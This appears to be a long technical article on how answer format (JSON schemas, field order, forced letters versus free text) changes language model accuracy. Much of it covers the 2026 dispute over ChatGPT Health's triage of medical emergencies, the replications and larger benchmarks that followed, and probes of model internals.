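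GPT-4o mini's scores on GSM8K and Last Letter were similar in every format, but on Shuffled Objects it got 95.1 percent in free text and between 79.7 and 89.8 percent with three ways of producing JSON. When Castillo added three solved examples, the gap grew, with 92.7 percent in free text and between 62.6 and 69.5 percent in JSON. So Kurt was right that poor prompts had exaggerated the original losses, but better prompts did not remove them for every model and task.

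### Why the order of the fields matters

Part of the original loss came from the order of the fields. In JSON mode, a setting that makes the output valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every Last Letter reply, so it had to answer before writing any reasoning.

Suppose the question is "A cinema charges $14 for adults and half that for children. What do two adults and three children pay?" Two schemas with the same fields can lead to different answers:

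| Order of fields | A possible reply |
|---|---|
| Reasoning, then answer | {"reasoning": "Two adults pay 28. Three children pay 7 each, which is 21. 28 + 21 = 49.", "answer": 49} |
| Answer, then reasoning | {"answer": 42, "reasoning": "Adults pay 14 and children pay less, so the total is 42."} |

With the reasoning first, the model writes 28, then 21, then their sum. Each number becomes part of the text from which it predicts the next token, so when it reaches the "answer" field it only has to copy 49. With the answer first, the model has to predict the number right after the question and the field name, so it must do all the arithmetic internally. If it writes 42, the reasoning that follows can't change the answer. The model may even write reasoning that supports 42, because that number is now part of the text it is continuing.

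The same point can be put in terms of probabilities. Let q be the question, r the reasoning and a the answer. The two orders split the probability of a reply differently:

reasoning first: P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

answer first: P(a | q) · P(r | q, a)

For a perfectly consistent predictor the two products would be equal, and the order wouldn't matter. To achieve that, the model would have to give each answer the probability

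P(a | q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) · P(a | q, r)

which is a sum over every line of reasoning it might have written. A model has only a fixed amount of computation per token in which to approximate this sum. It can do so well when the answer is a fact it remembers, but badly when the answer takes several steps.

This explains why a format that lowers accuracy on arithmetic may not lower it on classification. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) cites earlier experiments that support both parts of this explanation. On knowledge-heavy tasks, a model's answer was often determined before it wrote any reasoning, and models that a prompt had biased toward a wrong answer wrote plausible justifications for it.

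Another post by Castillo, *Structured outputs* (2024), tested whether it matters if the reasoning field comes before or after the answer field. GPT-4o answered the same reasoning puzzles three times with each order, and the program rejected replies with the fields in the wrong order. GPT-4o got 46.7 percent right with the reasoning first and 33.3 percent with the answer first. Each score had a margin of error of about 11 points, but the difference was statistically significant in a test that paired the results on each puzzle.

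Programmers don't always control the order of the fields in a model's output. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, Castillo traced a drop in scores to Google's interface, which sorted the fields alphabetically and so put "answer" before "reasoning", even though the programmer had asked for the reasoning first.

### The request, the constraint and the schema

Kurt's comparison had mixed the effect of asking for a format with the effect of constrained decoding. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated them by comparing free text with a prompt that asked for a format, then with the same prompt plus constrained decoding. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX (a typesetting language), and the tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. A language model judged the mathematics answers because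 a fixed rule had missed correct ones inside unfamiliar markup.

Asking six open models for a structured format lowered their accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing the format with constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant loss, 36 already showed it with the request alone. Constrained decoding raised the share of replies in valid form from 55.7 to 92.2 percent, but accuracy stayed about the same. Structured replies were usually shorter than free-form ones, with a median difference of 162 tokens, and answers changed from right to wrong most often where the length changed most. This suggests that asking for structure lowers accuracy partly by shortening the reasoning.

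Three recent commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost no accuracy when the prompt only asked for a format. But when constrained decoding forced GPT-5.4 nano to write XML, its mathematics score fell by 59 points, and it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7 percent with the same prompt and constraint. GPT-5.4 nano had probably learned to produce JSON under constraint but not XML.

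*Capacity, Not Format* seems to contradict the result for Claude Haiku 4.5, which lost 36 points on hard mathematics problems when it had to answer in JSON. But the schema in that comparison was much larger. It ran to 1,774 characters and asked for the model's understanding of the problem, the known values, the approach and a check of each step. When the paper tried schemas of different sizes on the same 100 problems, the apparent contradiction disappeared:

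| Model | Free reasoning | Answer field only | Short reasoning schema | Full schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3% | 91.7% | 95.7% | 93.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 55.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 36.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 42.3% |

A schema with one reasoning field did not measurably lower any model's accuracy, but one with only an answer field lowered GPT-4o's by 39 points. Both schemas required JSON, so the drop came from the missing reasoning, not the syntax. The other models probably wrote out some working anyway, since the prompt specified the format but nothing enforced it. When the interface restricted GPT-4o mini to the arguments of a function call, which left no room for working, it scored 10 percent.

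The full schema lowered scores in at least two ways. Almost half of Haiku's replies reached the 2,048-token limit, and raising the limit to 8,192 brought its score up to 84.0 percent, so truncation caused most of its loss. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit, and raising it hardly helped. It scored 53.7 percent when asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, so the length of the instructions explains only part of its loss. Sonnet's stability is less certain than it appears in the table. Two later runs with the full schema scored 60 and 63 percent, while its other scores held steady. The paper attributes this to changes in the service but has no direct evidence for that.

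For simple schemas, Yuan and colleagues also found little effect on GPT-4o. They report no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios, but these are 24 comparisons, each judged at two significance levels. At the 5 percent level, two comparisons showed an effect, which is again close to the number expected by chance, about one. One was a loss of 2.7 points with JSON and the other a gain of 3.7 with YAML. Several tests were too easy to reveal much, with scores above 94 percent. Another test was apparently too small, since a rise from 25 to 33 percent with JSON didn't reach significance. Small open models were more sensitive to format, and on some tasks they produced the requested format less than half the time.

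### Models that reason before they answer

A reasoning model reasons before it answers, even when the schema puts the answer first. This should remove most of the accuracy penalty, and the evidence largely supports this. When Lee and colleagues turned on reasoning in the six open models, the average effect of structured output on each test ranged from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 8, compared with free text that also followed reasoning. Without reasoning, the effect ranged from a loss of 11 points to a gain of 3. Yuan and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 was consistently unaffected by format.

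On 133 competition problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.3 points lower (seven problems) with the full JSON schema from *Capacity, Not Format*. The gap narrowed to 2.3 points (three problems) when the model could reason first. Neither gap is statistically significant.

Lee and colleagues also asked five models to write essays and other open-ended texts in LaTeX, which lowered quality scores by 5 to 16 points. The losses remained when the judge saw the text without the markup, and letting the models reason first did not close the gap. Writing the text normally and converting it in a second request recovered much of the loss for most models. On the reasoning tests, this two-step method significantly improved scores in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened them in two.

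An instruction to shorten the reasoning itself can still hurt a reasoning model. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, Marimuthu, Shraga and colleagues (2026) had four small models judge the urgency of 78 medical cases, then do it again with a stricter prompt that limited the explanation to two or three sentences. Accuracy fell from 50.0 to 29.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1 7B, the only reasoning model of the four, but rose from 59.0 to 74.4 percent for Mistral 7B. DeepSeek-R1 probably needed more room to reason, while Mistral's longer explanations probably led it to wrong answers, but nobody checked whether the instruction had actually shortened DeepSeek-R1's hidden reasoning.

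DeepSeek's advice to ask R1 for step-by-step reasoning and a boxed answer avoids this problem because it fixes the form of the answer without limiting the reasoning. A tester who needs JSON can do the same by keeping the schema short, putting the reasoning field before the answer field, and checking that the model's replies keep that order.

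## Exam questions or patient messages in tests of medical triage

Triage means deciding how soon a patient needs care and where they should get it. In 2026 two research groups disagreed about how often AI systems get this wrong, and the argument was largely about format. The first group had asked for exam-style answers. The second compared that format with messages a patient might send, first on its own cases and then on the first group's, and the two comparisons gave opposite results.

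### The ChatGPT Health study

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on January 7, 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York began testing it. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026), they reported that it "under-triaged" 52 percent of emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed.

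The team wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added data such as laboratory results and vital signs. Each of these 60 vignettes had 16 variants, making 960 prompts. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting to care. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct level of urgency, and for half of the vignettes they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

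Every prompt ended with the same answer scaffold. According to the study's supplement, it asked for an explanation of up to 150 words, then a single letter, then a confidence from 0 to 100 percent. The letters were:

- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency room now

The prompt also required the model to use only the information in the message, and to choose a letter even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. The explanation came before the letter, and the study log lists a reasoning version of GPT-5 mini as the model behind the product. The model could therefore reason before choosing, unlike GPT-4o under the answer-only schemas that lowered its mathematics scores.

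Only four of the 60 vignettes had D as the single correct answer. They came from two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood:

| Emergency vignette | Missed by ChatGPT Health |
|---|---|
| Asthma, with clinical data | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma, symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, with clinical data | 5 of 16 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |
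| Total | 33 of 64 (51.6%) |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 misses. The miss rate was 88 percent for asthma and 16 percent for ketoacidosis, so the headline figure averages two very different results and could have changed a lot with one more condition. When the team later tested four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Including those would lower the overall miss rate to about one in six, though OpenAI may have updated the product between the two tests.

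The 16 variants don't make up for the small number of emergencies. In the published peer review, a referee objected that changing race, gender and so on hardly affected the outcomes, so the study had not really stress-tested the model 960 times. Ramaswamy and colleagues agreed that these were not 960 independent scenarios and added that their finding might not extend to other emergencies.

The explanations are evidence that the letters reflected the product's recommendations. In the asthma replies, the product typically described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised prompt medical evaluation. In some ketoacidosis replies, it named the condition correctly and still chose C. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that even mild ketoacidosis is an emergency by definition. A grader who read only these explanations would probably have chosen C too, so misread answers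 don't explain the misses. The scaffold might still have affected the recommendation itself.

Before publication, the same referee had pointed out that the prompts did not resemble what a patient would write, and had suggested letting the model answer openly and sorting the replies into the four levels afterwards. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that they had tested no alternative prompts. They had chosen the fixed format because it makes scoring reproducible and leaves less to a grader's interpretation. They added to the paper that open-ended replies might contain more hedged advice. They also argued that their error rate was probably a lower bound, since real patients leave out information that the vignettes supplied.

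METR's evaluators treat a score under one prompt as the least a model can do, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues treated theirs as close to the best that patients could expect. OpenAI rejected this interpretation, and a spokesperson told Pulse, a British publication for doctors, that the study did not reflect how people typically use ChatGPT Health.

### The first reply

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested that objection in a paper posted in March. Its title attributed the failures to evaluation format, "not model capability". They wrote 17 scenarios and ran them on five models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each scenario had two patient-style messages, one realistic and one minimal. The models answered each message with and without the exam-style constraints, and two LLM judges converted the free-text replies into levels of urgency.

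Average accuracy was 63.6 percent with the constraints and 70.1 percent without them, a rise of 6.4 points before rounding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 14.7 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.6. The difference was statistically significant, but it came from 17 scenarios that the critics had written themselves.

One of those scenarios, an asthma attack, gave a much more dramatic result. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran it 25 times in each format and counted how often each model recommended emergency care:

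| Model | Forced letter | Free text | All the exam-style constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 16% | 100% | 4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24% | 100% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A smaller test on four of the models added the other constraints one at a time, telling the models to rely only on the message, ask no questions, and keep to 150 words. These made little difference. Removing the requirement to answer with a letter raised GPT-5.2's score from 5 to 10 correct answers out of 10, and Gemini 3 Flash's from 6 to 10.

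The three models that failed are a clear example of the hidden-ability view, because they could recognise the emergency but did not report it when asked for one letter. However, the 25 runs all used one scenario, and the one-letter format was not the only cause of the failures. When the asthma patient's message was cut to the minimum, all five models chose the emergency letter every time, even with the constraints. With the realistic message and the same constraints, Claude Opus 4.6 was wrong every time.

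Other data in the first study suggest that its result might not carry over to the original cases. Fraile Navarro and colleagues took the symptom-only asthma and ketoacidosis prompts that Ramaswamy's team had released and ran them both with the scaffold and stripped down to the patient's own words. With the scaffold, the five models recommended emergency care in 6 of 10 replies. Without it, the judges agreed on emergency care in only 1 of 20 replies and disagreed on 2 more. GPT-5.2, which nearly always failed the study's own asthma case under the full constraints, chose emergency care in all 16 variants of the original one.

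### The original vignettes in four formats

In October 2026 Fraile Navarro and colleagues published a version that added a full replication, running all 60 original vignettes through six models in four formats. For the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results, the original prompt lists the patient's symptoms, vital signs and test values under headings. The patient version gives the same facts in ordinary sentences and ends by asking whether to be seen right away or wait.

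| Format | Accuracy, 60 vignettes | Emergencies missed, 4 vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt with its scaffold | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording, scaffold removed | 80.6% | 35% |
| Patient message, one letter required | 84.4% | 21% |
| Patient message, free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Patient messages with free-text answers, the format closest to ordinary use, now scored lowest, 3.1 points below the original prompt. The difference was statistically significant and in the opposite direction from the first study. The word "only" was added to the paper's title, which is now *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*.

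The first and last rows differ in both the wording of the case and the form of the answer. A two-by-two table of the four formats can separate these two effects. The table uses only matched rows, meaning the same cases and models on both sides of a comparison, which puts the original prompt at 81.4 percent instead of 81.8.

| | Letter required | Free text | Effect of free text |
|---|---|---|---|
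| Original wording | 81.4% | 80.6% | −0.8 points |
| Patient wording | 84.4% | 78.7% | −5.7 points |
| Effect of patient wording | +3.0 points | −1.9 points | |

Removing the scaffold from the original wording lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, which was not a significant difference. Patient wording with a required letter raised accuracy by 3.0 points. If the two effects added up, patient wording with free text would score 83.6 percent (81.4 + 3.0 − 0.8). It scored 78.7 percent, 4.9 points lower. The overall deficit therefore appears only when patient wording and free text are combined, and a tester who changed one at a time would have missed it.

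The two studies found opposite effects when they compared patient messages with and without a required letter. Free-text answers did 6.4 points better in the first study and 5.7 points worse in the second. The studies used different scenarios and constraints, and the first used A for emergencies, while the original scale uses D. Nobody has tested which of these differences caused the reversal.

The top and bottom rows of the table also differ in more than wording. The original scaffold calls for an explanation before the letter, but the patient version with a required letter forbids any explanation. Removing the scaffold also removed the instruction to rely only on the message. Some of the 4.9 points could come from these differences.

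The rewriting may have altered the cases too. A clinician checked all 60 patient messages and found that eight did not convey the same urgency as the originals. Fraile Navarro and colleagues replaced eight of the rewrites, including one of the four emergencies, the ketoacidosis case with laboratory results.

Free text raised the miss rate on emergencies from 17 to 35 percent with exam wording and from 21 to 50 percent with patient wording. These increases barely affect overall accuracy because only 4 of the 60 vignettes are emergencies. The 18-point increase with exam wording lowers it by little more than one point. The 29-point increase with patient wording accounts for only about 2 of the 5.7 points lost, so most of that loss came from less urgent cases.

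### Same-day and conditional advice

Every free-text reply that counted as a miss recommended care on the same day, so the 50 percent miss rate does not mean that the models told half of these patients to wait until the next day or later. The scale has no level for same-day care. C means a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D means the emergency room now. The judges had to choose between the two, and they rated these replies C.

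In 60 percent of the missed replies, the advice to go to an emergency room depended on something the model asked the patient to check. Suppose the reply to a patient with asthma is, "See a doctor today, but go to the emergency room now if your inhaler stops helping." Its recommendation is a rule with two outcomes:

- if the inhaler has stopped helping, D
- otherwise, C

A real patient can check which condition applies and follow that advice, or write back with the answer. A single-turn test allows no reply, and the grader has to reduce the conditional advice to one letter. If it uses the main recommendation, it records C, which counts as a missed emergency.

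If 60 percent of the misses were conditional, the other 40 percent were unconditional recommendations for same-day care. These make up 20 percent of all free-text replies to the emergency vignettes, close to the 21 percent missed when the same messages required a letter answer. On this reading, much of the increase in misses comes from conditional advice that the scale can't represent.

Conditional advice can still be wrong. In the ketoacidosis vignette with laboratory results, the patient's blood tests already meet the diagnostic criteria. Asking this patient to watch for further symptoms delays treatment, and the original authors could fairly mark it as an error. In the symptom-only version the patient has no test results, so advice to measure blood sugar and ketones and go to hospital if they are high is easier to defend. A fair grader would have to check whether the patient's message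 already included the information that each condition in a reply depends on.

People who regard format sensitivity as a weakness of the model can also object that frightened patients may read only the first sentence of a reply. If that sentence tells them to call their doctor and the emergency signs come three paragraphs later, some will call their doctor instead of seeking emergency care. The benchmark doesn't measure what patients do, so it can't show how much harm this would cause.

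Grading software can also distort the results. In an extra test, Fraile Navarro and colleagues put detailed instructions before the patient messages, telling the model to act as an experienced clinician and to keep seriousness separate from urgency. Their first parser couldn't read answers with Markdown formatting and recorded too much urgency for the models that used it. After they fixed the parser, accuracy across nine model settings averaged about 82 percent, ranging from 66.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 90.0 percent for GPT-5.3 Instant. The long instructions therefore had no obvious advantage over the original prompt, though the set of models was different.

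### What the replication cannot separate

Each format produces a new response, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out, so their design measures sensitivity to format but can't show how many errors come from format and how many from ability. If a model answers D when it must pick a letter but writes "see a doctor today" in free text, it may have judged the case differently the second time, or it may have made the same judgment and expressed it in milder words, and the scores would be the same either way.

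To test whether the model judged the case less urgent or only worded its reply that way, a tester could let it reply freely and then ask, in the same conversation, which of the four letters matches its advice. An answer of D would suggest that the reply had understated the urgency, while C would suggest that the model had judged the case less urgent. The second request might prompt the model to reconsider, so the tester would also want blinded clinicians to grade the first reply. The next section covers another approach to the problem, which uses measurements taken inside models on these same vignettes.

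The replication also didn't test ChatGPT Health, a product with its own hidden instructions and safeguards. The six models it did test missed 17 percent of the emergencies under the original prompt, compared with 51.6 percent for ChatGPT Health. Both used the same scaffold, so the scaffold can't explain this gap. In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) put the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical literature. OpenEvidence missed 12.5 percent of the emergencies and declined to choose a level in 65 responses. These refusals were all to symptom-only prompts about milder cases, and the researchers counted them separately instead of as errors.

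The original study did find a weakness in ChatGPT Health, or at least in how it handled one asthma scenario in January 2026. Other systems did far better in the same format, so format can't be the whole explanation. We don't know whether ChatGPT Health would have done better or worse in free text, because nobody has published results for it in both formats.

Ramaswamy and colleagues do not seem to have replied to the replication in print, so their answers to the referees are the closest thing to a reply. Two of them, Omar and Klang, also co-wrote the OpenEvidence study, which kept the scaffold. The replication partly supports the original team's lower-bound argument, since the miss rate rose when the prompts looked more like patients' messages. However, the team had argued that real patients would leave out important facts, and the rewritten messages were meant to keep all of them. The rise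 therefore has a different cause from the one the team predicted, and it partly depends on counting conditional advice as a miss.

### Letters and conversations on 527 cases

Four emergency vignettes are too few to show how format affects triage in general. *AcuityBench* (Linzmayer, Lin and colleagues, May 2026) reports a much larger comparison. It combines five public collections of medical cases, including the ChatGPT Health vignettes, and uses the same four levels of urgency. Twenty emergency physicians labelled most of the cases. The main comparison covers 527 cases with one clear answer, about half of them emergencies.

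Each of 12 models answered every case five times in each of two formats. One required a letter. In the other the model replied as it would in a conversation, and GPT-4.1 judged which level of urgency the reply communicated. Linzmayer and colleagues took each model's most frequent answer per case. Accuracy differed significantly between the formats for eight of the models, with three doing better with letters and five in conversation. Here are five of the twelve:

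| Model | Accuracy: letter / conversation | Too little urgency: letter / conversation | Too much urgency: letter / conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.3% / 71.9% | 7.1% / 25.6% | 7.7% / 2.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 78.0% / 67.7% | 16.5% / 28.6% | 5.5% / 3.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.2% / 77.2% | 8.5% / 17.8% | 14.2% / 4.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.8% / 78.0% | 4.2% / 14.0% | 25.1% / 8.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53.3% / 61.9% | 15.4% / 35.7% | 31.3% / 2.5% |

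Of the twelve models, Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first when answering with letters and sixth in conversation, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from eighth to first. GPT-5.4 was equally accurate in both formats, so its format spread is zero, but it recommended too little urgency about twice as often in conversation as with letters.

Conversation moved accuracy in both directions, but for all 12 models it reduced the number of answers that were too urgent and increased the number that were not urgent enough. When a model's two answers to a case differed, the conversational one was less urgent 91 percent of the time on average. In emergencies, the replies often began with a mild recommendation, such as contacting a doctor, and later listed the signs that call for emergency care. The replication's free-text replies followed the same pattern.

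A simple model accounts for this. Suppose a language model forms an estimate u of how urgent a case is, and recommends emergency care when u exceeds a threshold t that depends on the format:

recommend emergency care if u > t(format)

If conversation raises the model's threshold for sending people to hospital, it sends fewer there unnecessarily but misses more emergencies, even though it still ranks the cases by urgency in the same order. That makes a model more accurate if it overreacts when choosing a letter, and less accurate if its threshold was already about right. Conversational answers did better on the two milder levels and letter answers on the two more urgent ones, so a test with fewer emergencies would have favoured conversation more often.

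The original study's log recorded GPT-5-mini as the model behind ChatGPT Health. GPT-5-mini gave too little urgency in 16.5 percent of cases when it answered with letters and 28.6 percent in conversation. If ChatGPT Health behaves like GPT-5-mini, removing the scaffold would not have made it look safer. That assumption is doubtful, because ChatGPT Health's results on the emergencies differed so much from those of other models.

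The size of the shift depends on the judge. On 132 conversational replies, GPT-4.1 chose the same urgency level as a human reader 75 to 84 percent of the time, while two human readers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time. The judge is about as consistent as people are, but people often disagree about how urgent a reply sounds.

### When free text did not soften the advice

Free text doesn't always lead to more missed emergencies. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots on 112 psychiatric vignettes, rewritten as long messages containing all the relevant facts. In the main test, the system prompt defined four levels of urgency and required the chatbot to give a letter for the level. In a second test, the system prompt asked for one sentence on what to do next, including when to seek any medical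 assessment, and didn't mention triage or the levels.

The models recognised 94.4 percent of emergencies when answering with letters and 96.2 percent in free text, and overall accuracy rose from 53.2 to 58.9 percent. Free text probably did not lower accuracy here because the models were asked for a single sentence with a time in it, which left little room for a mild opening followed by a list of exceptions. The result may also reflect differences between psychiatric emergencies and asthma, or the fact that each test used newly generated messages. Adding the same one-sentence request to the patient messages from the ChatGPT Health replication would help test the first explanation.

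Weilnhammer and colleagues also found evidence for the threshold account. The 15 chatbots ranked the cases similarly by urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels. Relabelling each chatbot's answers with a fixed rule, fitted to that chatbot on one set of messages, improved its accuracy on differently worded messages about the same cases without causing any emergencies to be missed. These results compare chatbots rather than formats, so they support only by analogy the idea that format shifts a threshold.

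### Tests with more than one turn

All these formats give the model one message and treat its first reply as final. A nurse on a telephone line would ask questions before deciding, but the original scaffold explicitly prohibited this. A model that can reply in free text instead of choosing a letter can ask a question, but it gets no response, so a good question can still be scored as a failure to decide.

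*CARE-Bench* (2026) changes the scoring to allow for this. It reveals a case over several turns and labels each turn with the action that the information so far supports: asking for clarification, self-care, seeing a professional or seeking urgent care. Asking a question is therefore correct when the patient hasn't yet said enough. Current models still made substantial errors, especially when they should have asked before giving advice. Single-turn scoring unfairly penalizes some conditional replies, but models don't reliably ask the right questions even when the scoring gives credit for asking.

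*ELICITED* (2026) studies the questions models ask when they play the triage clinician. A separate reader uses a fixed method to rate the urgency from what the model has found out, so a change in the rating reflects the information the model obtained rather than how it worded its advice.

Conversation also makes the task harder. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), which tested diagnosis rather than triage, gave 15 models the same cases as complete records and as consultations in which they had to question a simulated patient. Accuracy fell sharply in the consultations and stopped improving after about 6 to 12 turns, though the models kept asking relevant questions. They often stopped too early, missed findings that would have distinguished between diagnoses, or hedged. Resident physicians in matched simulations were nearly twice as accurate and needed fewer turns.

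Giving a model a complete record changes the task in a different way from making it answer with a letter instead of free text. With a complete record, the model only has to interpret facts that someone else has collected, while in a consultation it also has to find them. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji similarly says of the ChatGPT Health study that the accuracy of a model's advice depends heavily on the information it receives. The patient messages in the replication sounded natural, but they still included blood pressure, oxygen level and a list of test results whenever the original vignette did. Few people asking about their asthma would have all of that information.

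## Where in the model does the format act?

The triage scores don't show whether changing the format alters a model's judgment of a case or only how it expresses that judgment. With open models, researchers can look for the difference by recording the models' internal calculations. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to the 60 vignettes from the ChatGPT Health dispute.

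They compared two hypotheses. Under the representation-shift hypothesis, asking for a letter changes how the model represents the patient's case. Under the output-mapping hypothesis, the model represents the case in the same way, and the format changes how it turns that representation into an answer. Let c be the case, f the format, h the step that forms the representation and g the step that produces the answer:

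answer = g_f(h_f(c))

In representation shift, the format changes h, and with it the model's assessment of the case. In output mapping, the format changes only g, so the model assesses the case equally well with either format, and a better answer format could reveal that assessment.

### What the order of the prompt settles in advance

A language model represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and revises the vectors in a series of layers. In every layer, a mechanism named attention lets each token's vector take in information from other tokens. Attention in these models is causal, which means that a token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. The vector v at position t therefore depends on nothing that comes later:

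v_t = F(token₁, token₂, …, token_t)

If a patient's message fills the first 250 tokens of a prompt, the vectors for those tokens are the same whether the prompt then asks for a multiple-choice letter, asks for an essay or ends. Fraile Navarro and colleagues checked this in Gemma 3 12B and found that the vectors at the end of the message typically differed by 0.28 percent between the two formats, which is rounding error. In Qwen3-8B, the last token of the message could differ, because the tokenizer merges the final question mark with the line breaks that follow it when instructions come next.

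When the answer instructions come last, the output-mapping explanation is therefore partly true by construction, because the instructions can't change the model's initial processing of the case. From the first token of the instructions onward, however, the model may draw on the case again and form a different summary of it.

This guarantee disappears when the instructions come first, as they do in a system prompt. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) gave 17 instruction-tuned models the same 100 requests with and without each of 20 system prompts. They counted a layer as altered if the similarity between its vectors in the two runs fell below 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the 14 smaller models, formatting instructions altered 44.5 percent of the layers on average and personas altered 50.3 percent, compared with 4.9 percent for near-empty instructions.

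To test whether the layers altered by a system prompt affect the reply, Usama and Chang replaced the vectors in the five most altered layers with those from a run without the prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this changed the share of code in the reply more than the same replacement in the five least altered layers did. The test used ten programming requests per model. Instructions placed before a question change how a model processes it, but this experiment can't show whether the change reduces accuracy, because it measured what the reply looked like and not whether it was correct.

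### The same patients with and without a letter

In the main comparison, Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave each model a patient's message twice. One prompt contained only the message, and the other added 50 to 60 tokens that listed the four levels of urgency and asked the model to answer with a letter. Two LLM judges converted the free-text replies into these levels. The table also includes a test with shuffled options, described below.

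| Accuracy on 60 cases | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter, original options | 55.0% | 81.7% | 75.0% |
| Free text | 71.7% | 71.7% | 68.3% |
| Letter, shuffled options | 69.8% | 76.3% | 75.4% |

Free text raised the 4B model's accuracy by 16.7 points but lowered the 12B model's by 10.0 points and Qwen's by 6.7. The differences are statistically significant for both Gemma models but not for Qwen.

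On 14 cases, the 4B model was right in free text but wrong when it chose a letter. In 13 of them, it chose the letter for seeing a doctor in the next few weeks but recommended a visit within 24 to 48 hours in free text. Conditional advice accounted for many of the missed emergencies in the earlier replication, but it doesn't explain the 12B model's lower accuracy in free text, because the judges matched all four of that model's conditional replies to an acceptable level.

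Some failures didn't depend on the format. On the four vignettes where only emergency care was correct, the 4B model got none right, whether it answered with letters or in free text.

### Looking for urgency inside the model

A vector of several thousand numbers has no obvious meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites the vector as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large dictionary. Features often correspond to a recognisable kind of text. One feature in the 4B model, for example, responds most strongly to "blood" in "white blood cell count". The rewriting loses some information, with an error of about 14 percent for the Gemma models and 34 percent for Qwen.

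Fraile Navarro and colleagues then trained linear probes on the features to separate the 28 cases in which emergency care was an acceptable answer from the other 32. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each feature's strength by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers measured the probes' success by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen emergency case higher than a randomly chosen other case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

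| Model | Case text: letter / free text | Last token of the prompt: letter / free text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 / 0.962 | 0.871 / 0.879 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 / 0.994 | 0.836 / 0.796 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.999 / 1.000 | 0.525 / 0.485 |

The probes could decode urgency from the case text almost perfectly. They were less accurate at the last token, where the model chooses its letter or begins its reply, and in Qwen their accuracy fell to chance. The drop was statistically significant for the 12B model and Qwen but not for the 4B model.

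These figures are weaker evidence for output mapping than they seem. Causal attention guarantees nearly equal results for the case text under the two formats. The weakening at the last token is a real finding, but it was about as large in free text as with letters, so it can't alone explain why the formats gave different answers. Qwen chose an acceptable letter in 75 percent of cases even though the probe found nothing at its last token, so the information must have reached the answer in a form the probe couldn't detect, or in the five layers after the one probed.

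The comparison between positions is also uneven. For the case text, the probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the message, while for the end of the prompt it used only the values at one token. The near-perfect scores may also be inflated, because the researchers held out one vignette at a time, so the probe had usually trained on the other version of the same scenario, with the same correct answer.

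A second measurement tracked three medical features in each model, chosen because they respond to medical text and rarely to other text. They peaked inside the patient's message at least 98 percent of the time and were inactive at the token where the model produces its answer letter. Features that respond to clinical words are unlikely to respond to the end of a set of instructions, so this inactivity is not very surprising. The medical features were also not among the 20 strongest at the end of the free-text prompt.

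For the Gemma models, Fraile Navarro and colleagues also calculated how much each active feature pushed the output toward each letter:

contribution = a · (d · u)

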